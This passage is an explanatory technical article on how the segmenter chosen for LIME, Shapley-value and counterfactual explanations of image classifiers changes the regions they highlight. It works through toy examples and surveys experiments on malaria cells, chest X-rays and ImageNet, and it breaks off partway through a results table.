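# How the choice of segmentation model changes explanations of image classifiers, and how to test for it

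## What does a segmenter do inside an image explanation?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The output doesn't include reasons, so many methods try to supply them from outside the classifier. Many of these methods start by using a second program, the segmenter, to divide the picture into regions, or segments. The user then gets a statement about those segments, such as that one raised the probability of "guitar" or that blotting out another would have changed the answer. The segmenter is normally unrelated to the classifier, built by other people for other purposes. Whoever wants the explanation chooses the segmenter, often by leaving a default setting unchanged.

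Such explanations can reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong part of the picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the most widely used methods, in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested it on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained the classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 people who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they also saw the regions LIME highlighted, 3 did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

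### LIME on one photograph

The same paper has a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME's highlighted regions suggest that the fretboard led the network to predict "electric guitar". LIME finds these regions in a few steps, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the standard software's defaults.

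The segmenter first divides the photograph into *d* segments. The default segmenter is the Quickshift algorithm, which produces superpixels, or patches of nearby pixels with similar colour. One picture might yield 72 segments and another around 100. The segments form a partition, so every pixel belongs to exactly one segment.

LIME then makes altered copies of the photograph, 1,000 by default. In each copy, every segment independently has a 50% chance of being covered by a fill. The default fill is the segment's own average colour. The 2016 paper used grey, and other options include black, the average colour of the whole picture, a blur, or newly generated content. A fill is needed because a vision network cannot take a picture with holes in it. For that reason, Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, call the removal of a superpixel an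 ill-defined procedure. A weak fill can leave the object quite recognisable. LIME records each copy as a row *z* of *d* ones and zeros and sends the copy to the classifier, which returns a probability *y* for the label in question, say "electric guitar".

Copies that resemble the original count for more. If *s* segments are off, the weight of a copy is

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) ), with ν = 0.25 by default.

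LIME gives a weight of about 0.5 to a copy with half its segments missing and about 0.02 to one with nine tenths missing. But it decides whether to keep each segment by a coin toss, so with 100 segments, nearly every copy is missing between 40 and 60 of them. LIME therefore learns mostly from images with about half their content gone, although the word "local" in its name may suggest smaller changes.

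The last step is to fit a linear model,

y ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d,

to the 1,000 rows by weighted least squares, with a penalty that discourages large coefficients (ridge regression). The coefficient β_j is the attribution of segment *j*, the number that stands for its influence on the prediction. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what this number settles down to as the copies multiply. In the simple case where all copies count equally, it is the classifier's average score over the copies that show segment *j*, minus its average score over the copies that hide it. The software then displays the segments with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

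Every pixel in a segment gets the same importance score, and the explainer hides only whole segments, never parts of one. LIME can therefore single out a guitar's fretboard only if some segment roughly follows its outline. Some classifier behaviour cannot be explained with any segmentation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that switching superpixels on and off cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint is in every superpixel.

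### Shapley values and removal counterfactuals

LIME's coin tosses and weights are one way of turning "what happens without this segment?" into a number. The Shapley value is another. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperated. Here the players are the segments and the payoff is the classifier's score. Write v(S) for the score when only the segments in the set S are visible and a fill covers the rest. The Shapley value of segment *i* is then

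φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves *i* out. That looks worse than it is. Imagine starting from a fully covered picture and uncovering the segments one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the jump in the score when segment *i* appears, and the first is the chance that exactly the segments in S came before it. The Shapley value is the average jump over all orders.

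Suppose a picture has two segments, the neck and the body of a guitar. The classifier's score is 0.1 with both covered, 0.3 with only the neck visible, 0.2 with only the body, and 0.9 with both. The neck adds 0.2 if it is uncovered first and 0.7 if it is uncovered second, so its value is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives the body 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, the total rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9.

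Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and Shapley values are closely related. Both explain a score as a constant plus one number per on/off switch. Of all explanations in that form, only the Shapley values meet three conditions the paper sets, including that the numbers add up to the actual score. LIME's usual weights break at least one of these conditions, but the same regression with different weights returns the Shapley values. Computing them exactly is impractical for most pictures (100 segments have about 10³⁰ subsets), so programs estimate them from a sample of subsets. The Shapley formula doesn't define what a player is, either. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists superpixels, patches, object proposals and semantic masks as candidates.

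A removal counterfactual drops the numbers and asks which segments would have to go for the prediction to change. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, define it for an image *I* that the classifier C assigns to class *c*. It is a set of segments E with two properties:

- C(I without E) ≠ c, so removing E changes the class;
- C(I without E′) = c for every smaller part E′ of E, so no part of E would have been enough.

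The second property makes the set irreducible, though a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the picture.

Their search method, SEDC, first removes each segment on its own. If no single removal changes the class, it takes the segment whose removal lowers the score most, tries removing each of the others along with it, and continues from the best combination so far. In a photograph of a chihuahua that Quickshift had cut into 37 segments, replacing two segments near the nose with the picture's average colour changed the prediction to "French bulldog". The search alone does not guarantee an irreducible explanation, but it usually finds one. Of the explanations for 100 cat pictures, 96 were irreducible, 2 were not, and 2 took too long to check.

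Removing the segments with the highest attributions does not always change the predicted class, even when the segmentation stays the same. Vermeire and Martens tested LIME and a Shapley approximation on the same number of cat pictures. From each picture, they removed the method's top segments, as many as SEDC had needed to change the class. The class changed in 49% of cases for LIME and 62% for the Shapley values.

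### How segmenters divide a picture

All of these methods accept a partition from any source. The older sources are hand-written rules about colour and position.

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) starts with a regular grid of cluster centres. It assigns each pixel to the nearby centre that is closest in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats both steps. The user sets the approximate number of segments and the "compactness", which is how much position counts relative to colour. At high compactness, the segments are nearly square and depend little on the content of the picture.

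Quickshift works in the same five dimensions but groups pixels by density. It links each pixel to its nearest neighbour in a denser area, cuts the links that are too long, and makes each group of pixels that are still linked a segment. The user sets distances rather than the number of segments, so the granularity (the number and size of segments) depends on the image.

Felzenszwalb's method links neighbouring pixels in a network and merges two regions when the difference between them is small compared with the variation inside them. A clear sky can therefore end up as one large segment beside dozens of tiny ones. Watershed treats the image as a landscape in which sharp changes in brightness or colour are ridges. It floods the landscape from a set of starting points and draws a boundary wherever two pools meet.

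A plain grid ignores the content of the picture, and so do Voronoi cells, which come from spreading points over the picture and giving each pixel to the nearest one. This makes them good controls. *MOXIE* (Chowdhury and Dubey, 2026), a study of medical image classifiers, includes Voronoi cells as a baseline for this reason. If an explanation does as well on them as on SLIC's segments, following the colours in the picture did not improve it. At the other extreme, some segmenters are designed for one kind of picture. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) cuts scanned pages along the boxes that text-recognition software draws around the writing.

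Pretrained segmenters learn where to draw boundaries by training on large collections of images that people or other models have already segmented. DETR, which Nicolas Carion and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, is an object detector built on a transformer. It has a fixed set of learned "queries", each of which predicts either one object or no object. With an added mask component, it produces a panoptic segmentation, which covers both countable objects, such as individual dogs, and background material, such as grass or wall. DETR assigns each pixel to the mask with the highest score there, so the segments do not overlap. Each segment also has a label from the training set's list of categories. An object outside that list gets its own segment only if DETR mistakes it for something on the list.

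Meta's SAM (Segment Anything Model, 2023) has no list of labels. Given a point or a box, it returns masks for whatever seems to be there. To segment a whole picture, software prompts it with a grid of points, such as 32 by 32, then discards unstable, low-quality and duplicate masks. The result is usually a few dozen regions that look sensible to a person, but they need not partition the picture. *Region-Based Representations Revisited* (Shlapentokh-Rothman, Blume and colleagues, 2024) explains that one mask may cover a car while others cover its tyre and licence plate, and that some pixels fall in no mask. SAM 2 (2024) extends the model to video and generates automatic masks for still pictures from the same kind of point grid, with the same overlaps and gaps.

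SAM's masks are awkward for LIME because they can overlap and can leave parts of the image uncovered. If the car's mask is off and the tyre's is on, it is unclear whether the tyre's pixels should be visible, and pixels outside every mask are never switched on or off. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) therefore turns SAM's masks into a partition before running LIME. Explain Any Concept computes Shapley values over SAM's masks, and *ShapBPT* (2026) objects that this method depends entirely on SAM finding every relevant region at the outset. The objection is fair, but it applies to any method that fixes its segments in advance, including LIME.

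SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) accepts words and example images as prompts, as well as points and boxes. Given a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", it returns a mask for every instance in the picture, whereas its predecessors returned one object per prompt. Researchers have begun to use it in explanations. *SAM-Sode* (2026) applies it to a detector of tiny bacteria, and *ESSI* (2026) uses SAM 3's masks to sort the internal features of an image generator into those inside and outside a named concept. *ConEx* (2026), which produces saliency maps, instead gets its concept regions from GroundedSAM, an earlier system that combines SAM with a text-driven detector.

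Text prompts add another choice, because someone or something has to supply the words. Even a plain word can leave the boundary unclear. Carion and colleagues give the example of whether "mirror" includes the frame. The segmenter's interpretation determines whether the explanation method removes the frame along with the glass.

### Where the segmenter enters

LIME, Shapley values over segments and removal counterfactuals all run the segmenter before querying the classifier. The segments are the parts of the picture that can be kept or removed, so they determine which altered pictures the classifier can receive. For example, one segmenter might cut a square picture into four quadrants and another into four horizontal strips of equal height. If removed segments are filled with black, each partition allows 16 different pictures, but only 4 are the same in both: the untouched one, the all-black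 one, and the two with the top or bottom half missing. Apart from these 4, the two explanations are based on the classifier's outputs for different pictures. In a search like SEDC, the difference can also build up, because each output determines which combination of segments the search tries next.

A segmenter can also come in after the classifier has run. Integrated gradients, for example, gives every pixel an attribution by adding up the gradient of the classifier's score as the image fades in from a blank. The finished map can then be summed over segments to make it readable. Changing the segmenter at this stage doesn't change the queries to the classifier, so anyone who has kept the pixel map can redo the summary in seconds. The ranking of regions may still change a good deal, because sums favour large segments and averages favour small ones that contain a peak.

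*SAM-Sode* prompts SAM 3 with individual attribution points and the detector's own box. The resulting mask can include pixels that had no weight in the original attribution map, so the segmenter does more than add up existing attributions.

Garreau and Mardaoui found that when a classifier's output varies smoothly with the pixels, LIME's coefficients are close to integrated gradients summed over the same superpixels. Segmenting before or after computing attributions then gives similar results, so the summed map is a useful check. Deep networks don't always meet this smoothness condition.

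The last place a segmenter can act is in scoring the explanation. Deletion and insertion tests record the classifier's confidence as regions are covered from most to least important, or uncovered in that order on a blank picture. A good ranking should make confidence fall fast in the deletion test and rise fast in the insertion test. If the regions come from a segmenter, it again determines which altered pictures the classifier receives, but this can change only the score because the explanation is already finished. Telnoff and colleagues rank and mask the same regions on which LIME computed its attributions, so replacing SLIC with a grid in their set-up changes both the explanation and the test used to score it.

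## Why does the explanation change when the classifier does not?

A picture of just four cells is enough to show the effect, and small enough to work through by hand. Call the cells a, b, c and d, and suppose that a classifier's score for "guitar" is

f = 0.1 + 0.6ab + 0.3c.

Each letter is 1 if its cell is visible and 0 if a black fill covers it. Cells a and b together add 0.6 if both are visible and nothing if only one is, like the neck and body of a guitar for a classifier that needs both. Cell c adds 0.3 on its own. Cell d is bare wall and has no effect. The whole picture scores 1.0, and the predicted class changes when the score falls below 0.5.

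Three segmenters divide this picture differently. The first keeps the four cells separate. The second joins a and b, which happens to suit this classifier. The third joins a with d and b with c, as a colour-based segmenter might if the guitar's neck matched the wall behind it.

| Partition | Shapley values, in order | Irreducible removal counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0 | {a} or {b} |
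| {a,b}, {c}, {d} | 0.6, 0.3, 0 | {a,b} |
| {a,d}, {b,c} | 0.3, 0.6 | {a,d} or {b,c} |

In the last row, the wall (d) gets credit although the classifier ignores it. If {a,d} appears first, the score stays at 0.1, because the fill still covers b. If it appears second, the score rises from 0.4 to 1.0. The average increase is 0.3, and a heat map gives a and d the same colour. The counterfactuals differ for a similar reason. Covering a alone lowers the score to 0.4, which changes the class, but under the third partition a can't be covered without d.

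Every row is correct. The function f is the same throughout, and the partition only limits the pictures on which the explainer can evaluate it. There are 16 such pictures with four separate cells, 8 with the second partition and 4 with the third. Sokol and Flach (2024) argue in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* that the choice of representation, which for images means the segments and the fill, defines the question that an explanation answers. Asking what a contributes is different from asking what a and d contribute together, but a heat map looks much the same for both questions.

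### When merged segments simply add up

In the table, the value of a merged segment is always the sum of its cells' values. For example, {b,c} gets 0.3 + 0.3. If this held for every classifier, changing the segmenter would only change which cell values are added together.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that it holds if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of features, and features in different groups are statistically independent. The independence condition is needed because their method averages over likely values of the hidden features. If hidden features are instead replaced with a fixed value, such as black, the condition on the score is enough.

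The four-cell classifier violates that first condition under the third partition, because the pair ab crosses a segment boundary, but the values still add up. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains why by breaking a score into the effects of single features, pairs, triples and so on. The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the players involved, so when a pair is split between two segments, each segment gets half of the pair's effect, both before and after merging. Differences appear only when three or more features interact across segments.

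A region's attribution can change when the segmenter changes boundaries elsewhere in the image. Suppose a second classifier has the score g = 0.1 + 0.9abc, which rises above 0.1 only when all three cells are present. With separate cells, a, b and c get 0.3 each. If the segmenter joins a and b, two players share the 0.9, so {a,b} and c get 0.45 each. The attribution of c has risen by half, although its pixels, its boundary and the classifier are unchanged.

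How much this matters for a real network depends on how many parts of the picture the network combines. Object recognition presumably involves many combinations of more than two parts. Jullum and colleagues note that there is "no gold standard" for grouping features, and suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be informative.

### Counterfactuals under a finer partition

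Removal counterfactuals are more orderly. One partition refines another if it keeps all of the other's boundaries; it may add others. The partition into four separate cells refines both of the other partitions in the table. Any two partitions have a common refinement, formed by laying one over the other and keeping every boundary.

If the fill depends only on which pixels are missing, and not on how the segmenter grouped them, then every counterfactual from a coarse partition contains an irreducible counterfactual of any finer one. Let E be a counterfactual from the coarse partition. The finer partition keeps every coarse boundary, so E is also a union of fine segments, and removing it produces the same altered picture and the same change of class. Among the sets of fine segments inside E whose removal changes the class, including E itself, let S be one with the fewest segments. Any smaller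 part of S has fewer segments, so removing it cannot change the class, and S is therefore irreducible.

Splitting segments into smaller ones cannot increase the smallest area whose removal changes the class, because every region that could be removed before can still be removed, along with some new ones. In the four-cell picture, that area is half the picture under either coarse partition and a quarter when each cell is its own segment.

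These results have limits. They concern the smallest counterfactual that exists, while a step-by-step search such as SEDC may stop at a larger one, and nothing guarantees that it does better with finer segments. They also run in one direction only. Suppose that d counts against the guitar:

h = 0.3 + 0.4ab + 0.3c − 0.2d.

The whole picture scores 0.8. Covering a lowers the score to 0.4 and changes the class, but covering a and d together lowers it only to 0.6, which doesn't change the class. So {a} is a counterfactual when each cell is its own segment, but the coarse segment {a, d} is not.

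In practice, one segmenter's partition rarely refines the other's. Each counterfactual from either segmenter then contains an irreducible counterfactual from the common refinement, but the two segmenters' counterfactuals may contain different ones. With the original classifier f, one user might receive {a,d} and another {b,c}. These explanations share no pixels, yet both are correct, because f needs both a and b to keep its original classification, and covering either one changes it.

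Whether covering a given set of pixels changes the class depends only on the classifier and the fill, so anyone can check it with one query without knowing which segmenter proposed the set. Whether the set is irreducible also depends on how the segmenter divides the image. The set {a,b} is irreducible if the segmenter joins the two cells, but reducible if it separates them. Similarly, a finer segmenter might have found a smaller patch that was enough to change the class within the two segments near the nose in Vermeire and Martens's chihuahua photograph.

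Attributions cannot be checked so simply. The classifier and the fill determine the score of any one altered picture, but a Shapley value averages over many altered pictures, and the partition determines which ones, so neither 0.3 nor 0.45 is the true value of c for the classifier g.

### Fills that depend on the partition

The refinement results apply when removed pixels are replaced with black, the average colour of the whole picture or a blur of the original. They can also apply when the replacement is generated. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced a variant of LIME in which a generative network fills the removed area. The network works from the picture and a mask of the missing pixels, so the fill does not depend on how those pixels were grouped, at least if any randomness in the network is held fixed.

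LIME's default fill, each segment's own mean colour, does not qualify, because moving a boundary changes the fill on both sides of it. For example, a classifier might detect a black square next to a white one. If one segment contains both squares, removing it leaves a uniform grey patch and the class changes. If each square is its own segment, filling it with its mean colour leaves the image unchanged. The coarse partition therefore has a counterfactual and the finer one has none, the opposite of what the refinement results would suggest.

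This effect also occurs in real photographs, though it is milder. In the earlier version of their paper, Sokol and Flach give the example of a picture that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. The probability was still 77% when every segment but one was covered in its own mean colour, but fell to 9% when those segments were covered in black. They also divided 100 ImageNet photographs into between 5 and 40 SLIC segments, covered more and more of the segments at random, and measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. Six fixed colours and random colours all had much the same effect at every granularity. Mean colours changed the probability less, and the difference grew as the segments got smaller, because a small segment tends to be nearly uniform already.

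When a comparison of coarse and fine segments uses the default fill, both the boundaries and the strength of the removal change.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME estimates its attributions from randomly altered copies of the image, so part of any difference between two runs is due to chance. Using enough copies removes that part, but Garreau and Mardaoui proved that it does not remove the differences between segmenters.

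They assume that the classifier's score is bounded, as a probability is, that the partition is fixed, and that the regression has no ridge penalty. They argue that the default penalty matters little with 1,000 copies and about 100 segments. Under these assumptions, as the number of copies grows, the coefficients converge to values that depend on the classifier, the picture, the fill and the partition. More copies bring each segmenter's explanation closer to its own limit, and the limits can differ.

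The theorem also gives a number of copies that is certain to suffice. For the coefficients to be within a distance ε of their limit, except with probability η, it is enough that *n* is at least of the order of

max(M, M²) · ε⁻² · d⁷ · exp(4/ν²) · log(8d/η),

where M is the bound on the score, *d* the number of segments and ν the width of LIME's weighting. Doubling the number of segments multiplies this by at least 128. It is a very cautious bound. At the default ν = 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the formula proves convergence and is useless for choosing a sample size.

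Garreau and Mardaoui calculated the limits exactly for simple classifiers. One of these is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the fill is black and the shape is present. If the whole shape lies inside one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If segment boundaries split the shape among *p* segments, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), because a segment can change the output only in copies that show all the other pieces of the shape, and each of those pieces has an even chance of being visible. Runs of LIME with 1,000 copies on a handwritten digit matched the prediction.

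If any part of the shape, however small, crosses into a second segment, the main segment's coefficient drops from 1 to about 0.5, and the second segment also gets about 0.5. Moving a boundary by one pixel can therefore halve an attribution. Boundaries can move even when the segmenter stays the same. *LIMEcraft* (2021) presents a tool for drawing superpixels by hand, developed in response to problems with medical images. It warns that noise in an image can change the superpixels, and so change the areas LIME marks as relevant.

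The total credit shrinks as well. Five pieces at 1/16 each add up to 0.31, and ten pieces at 1/512 each add up to 0.02. Shapley values give each of the *p* pieces 1/p, so the total stays at 1. Two methods that nearly agree on a coarse partition can therefore give very different values on a fine one, although both still rank the pieces equally.

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, the coefficient of a segment is

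β_j = Σ λ_u (x_u − r_u),

where the sum runs over the pixels *u* in the segment, λ_u is the classifier's weight, x_u the original value and r_u the fill. With a fixed fill, redrawing a boundary only moves terms from one sum to another. That is the best case for comparing segmenters, since all of their explanations are totals of the same pixel map.

By default, LIME hides a segment by filling it with the segment's mean color. If a classifier's score is the average brightness of the picture, all its weights are equal, and the differences from the mean within any segment add up to zero, so hiding a segment doesn't change the score. LIME therefore gives every segment of every partition a coefficient of zero, which makes the explanations consistent but uninformative.

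### More segments need more queries

Finer segments avoid some of these problems but require more computation. For exact Shapley values, Jullum and colleagues calculate that grouping 50 features into 5 reduces the computation by a factor of more than 10¹³. Sampling avoids most of that computation but adds noise to the estimates.

In LIME, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 2σ/√n, where σ is the typical scatter of the scores around the fitted line and n is the number of copies. With 1,000 copies and a scatter of 0.2, that is 0.013. If the coefficients add up to 0.8, they average 0.016 over 50 segments, slightly more than the standard error, but 0.004 over 200 segments, well below it. Restoring the 50-segment ratio of average coefficient to standard error would take 16 times as many copies, if the scatter stayed the same.

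The regression can also miss a feature if the classifier needs many segments at once to recognize it. If a feature is spread over ten segments, only one random copy in 1,024 shows all of it, on average. A sample of 1,000 copies then has a 38% chance of containing no such copy, which leaves the regression with no data on how the classifier responds to the whole feature.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) show this in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, with a photograph that a network classified as a hyena with a probability of 99.46%. They divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments and ran LIME with 1,000 copies each time. At 50 segments, the scores varied enough for some segments to stand out. With more segments, the scores bunched together, and the coefficients became smaller and more alike. The published maps are averages of ten runs, so a single unlucky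 sample does not explain the change.

The scores can also cluster near the top of the range. In a photograph of an indigo bunting with 84 superpixels, the mean-colour fill left most copies with a high probability, while black produced scores across the whole range. Similar scores can therefore mean that the fill destroys too much or too little, and the regression works poorly in both cases.

The explanation changes partly because LIME usually hides about half the picture. The Shapley formula, by contrast, gives the same total weight to every number of visible segments, from none to nearly all. Rashid and colleagues borrow this idea by drawing a probability between 0 and 1 for each copy of the image and keeping each segment with that probability. They then correct the weights for the copies they have oversampled. On the hyena image, the resulting maps highlighted the same spot at all four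 granularities, with no additional queries.

They repeated the comparison on 150 ImageNet photographs. For some, ordinary sampling gave almost uniform coefficients, while the new scheme picked out a distinct region. The two schemes agreed where the ordinary sample already covered a good range of scores. Some of the apparent effect of granularity in LIME therefore comes from how LIME samples. But there is no known correct map to compare these with, so a region that stands out is not necessarily the one the classifier used.

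### Small features in large segments

Coarse segments need fewer classifier queries but can hide small features. Suppose a printed code of 200 pixels accounts for 0.5 of a classifier's score, and the segmenter puts it inside a region of 10,000 pixels. LIME and Shapley values describe the effect of the whole segment, so if masked segments are filled with black and nothing else in the region affects the score, the segment is still assigned 0.5. It ranks as high as the code would alone, but the highlighted area is 50 times the size of the code, and a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

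A method that averages over segments dilutes the signal. The 0.5 signal spread over 10,000 pixels comes to 0.00005 per pixel, compared with 0.0025 if the code had its own segment. Regions with weaker but more widespread effects can then rank above the code.

Opposite effects in one segment can also cancel. For the classifier h from earlier, in which d counts against the guitar, the separate cells have Shapley values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.2. If one segment contains both a and d, its value is zero, although covering a alone would change the class. A low attribution for a large segment is therefore weak evidence that its contents don't affect the classifier's output.

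Finer segments do not always show the importance of a small feature better. If each removed segment is filled with its mean colour, a dark code inside a large pale segment disappears, because the mean is pale. If the code has its own tight segment, the fill leaves a dark smudge in the same place. A classifier that responds to dark marks there may respond to the smudge as it did to the code, and the explanation would then understate the code's importance.

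### Averaging over segments and retrained classifiers

*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that superpixels make explanations more stable across networks trained on slightly different data. The paper starts from a gradient map, which shows how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel. Two such networks can have quite different gradient maps for the same picture. To reduce this difference, the paper replaces each pixel's gradient with the average over its superpixel.

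A method is ε-uniformly stable if, for two training sets that differ in at most one example, the expected distance between the resulting maps is at most ε for any picture. The generalisation error of such a method is provably also at most ε. This error is the difference between training pictures and new ones in how far the method's map is from that of an ideal network fitted to unlimited data. If the pixel map is ε-uniformly stable, averaging it over segments gives a map that is ε′-uniformly stable for some ε′ no larger than ε, so averaging never makes the stability worse.

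The reason is simple. Subtract one network's map from the other's. Averaging leaves the mean of this difference in each segment and discards the variation around it. If two pixels in a segment differ by +0.2 and −0.2, the averaged maps agree there. If both differ by +0.2, averaging doesn't help. The same reasoning gives an exact formula for how much closer the averaged map is to the ideal network's. The squared distance falls by

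Σ |S| · Var_S(difference),

where the sum runs over the segments, |S| is the number of pixels in a segment and Var_S is the variance of the difference within it.

The theorem and the stability result show only that averaging does not raise the upper bound on the generalisation error. The actual error could increase even if the bound fell, so the paper's conclusion that averaging reduces the error itself goes further than the results it cites.

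The proof holds for any partition that depends only on the picture and is the same for both networks, even if the segments are poor. Random groups of pixels qualify, and so does a single segment covering the whole picture, which would produce a map of one flat colour. This stability has to be weighed against how well the map reflects the classifier.

Gong and colleagues checked this on 200 ImageNet pictures by measuring the correlation between a region's average importance and the fall in probability when they masked it. For plain gradients, the correlation was 27.9% with pixel maps, 27.2% with superpixels and 24.1% with random groups. For integrated gradients, superpixels raised it slightly, from 30.8% to 31.7%, while random groups cut it to 4.6%. Small superpixels made the explanations much more stable with little loss of correlation, but very large ones lowered both. They recommend between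 1,000 and 2,000 superpixels per picture, far more than the hundred or so that LIME typically uses.

In the stability experiments, using superpixels made the maps of separately trained networks much more similar on a standard structural similarity index. We should expect some of that increase whatever the networks do, because averaging both maps over the same partition gives them the same outlines.

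With two segmenters and one classifier, the guarantee no longer applies, and averaging can create a difference where there was none. For example, if cells a, b, c and d have the values 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, averaging over {a,b}, {c} and {d} leaves the map unchanged, but averaging over {a,d} and {b,c} changes it to 0.15, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.15. The two resulting maps are 0.21 apart by the paper's measure of distance, even though they came from the same network and gradients.

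## How much do highlighted regions change between rule-based segmentation methods?

Several experiments have measured the segmenter's effect on explanations for real images. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, running LIME with four superpixel methods on microscope images of blood cells.

They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, to recognise malaria, and it classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. They then picked 100 test images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked that sign by hand. For the 85 images that the network classified correctly, they compared the marked area with the segment that LIME ranked highest, using the Jaccard coefficient. This is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical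 regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap.

Schallner and colleagues found a mean overlap of 0.52 with Quickshift at LIME's default settings. They tuned three other methods to maximise this score, reaching 0.86 with Felzenszwalb's method, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed, a variant of watershed that produces more even segments. When they tuned Quickshift too, its score rose to 0.89. Tuning Quickshift therefore raised the overlap by 0.37, about three times the range of 0.12 across the four tuned algorithms.

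These numbers compare each segmenter with a person, but they also limit how much the segmenters' highlights can differ from each other. One minus the Jaccard coefficient is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two highlights is at most the sum of their distances from a third region and at least the difference. Default Quickshift is 0.48 from the hand-marked area on average and Compact-Watershed is 0.02 from it, so their highlights are 0.46 to 0.50 apart on average and overlap by only 0.50 to 0.54. The same calculation gives an overlap of 0.87 to 0.91 for tuned Quickshift and Compact-Watershed, and at least 0.94 for SLIC and Compact-Watershed. Most of the disagreement disappeared when all the methods had the same target.

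An overlap of 0.98 is surprisingly high for a superpixel and a hand-marked area, and a standard deviation of 0.006 across 85 images is surprisingly low. Perhaps the calculation also counted the background outside both regions as overlap. If so, a highlight in the wrong place could still score well. For example, if the parasite covers 2% of the image and LIME highlights a separate spot of the same size, the two regions disagree on only 4% of the pixels, so the score would be 0.96. Default Quickshift may then have scored low mainly because its segments were large.

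Schallner and colleagues also tried photographs of stressed and healthy tobacco plants, but the classifier was right on only half of the test images, so they dropped that case.

### Chest X-rays and lymph nodes

In *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*, Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024) ran a larger comparison of the same kind. They used LIME to explain a network's predictions on 2,000 X-rays that radiologists had marked with boxes around abnormalities. They gave LIME 3,000 altered copies of each image and segmented the images with SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method and Quickshift, each with default and tuned settings. They measured how well the highlighted area matched the boxes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is lower for a better match.

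Quickshift again ranked last, but the gaps between methods were small. For the condition the network scored as most likely, the divergence ranged from 0.558 for tuned SLIC to 0.619 for default Quickshift. Tuning had a large effect on the malaria images, but here it improved no method by more than 0.018.

In the paper's examples, explanations with a divergence of about 0.57 had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.07 to 0.10 with the radiologists' boxes. The average divergences of 0.56 to 0.62 therefore suggest that all six versions of LIME mostly highlighted areas the radiologists had not marked. LIME may have failed to identify what the network used, or the network may have relied on other parts of the image.

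Comparing explanations with regions marked by people cannot separate these two possibilities. A faithful explanation of the husky-and-wolf classifier described earlier would highlight the snow, so it would score close to zero against an expert's outline of the wolf. Such studies show that the highlighted region moves when the segmenter changes, but not which region the classifier used.

The number of segments usually changes along with the algorithm. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* (2019) controls for this by making SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb's method produce equal numbers of segments on images of tissue. When tumour tissue filled an image and looked much the same throughout, LIME gave every segment a weight close to zero, because the rest of the image still showed a tumour whichever segment was missing. Felzenszwalb's method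 was sometimes an exception because it grouped similar regions together. Segments can still differ in size when their number is fixed, and a very large segment can receive weight that LIME would not give to any of its parts.

### A grid against SLIC on 1,000 photographs

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) compares the choice of segmenter with the other choices that go into an explanation. Pihlgren and Främling recombined parts of several well-known methods into more than 300 versions and ran them all on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

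The segmenter was either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC with 49 starting points. Both divide the image about equally finely, so any difference should come from where the boundaries ran. With both, covered segments were filled with the mean colour of the ImageNet training images, fading out towards each segment's edges.

They computed each segment's attribution with LIME's regression, a weighted version of that regression that approximates Shapley values (SHAP), and two simpler formulas. PDA (Prediction Difference Analysis) subtracts the average score when a segment is covered from the original score. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations) uses the average score when the segment is visible. They rated each map by its symmetric relevance gain, which is the classifier's average confidence when the least important pixels are removed first minus its average confidence when the most important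 pixels are removed first. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Segmenter and attribution | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one value per segment | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC, one value per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
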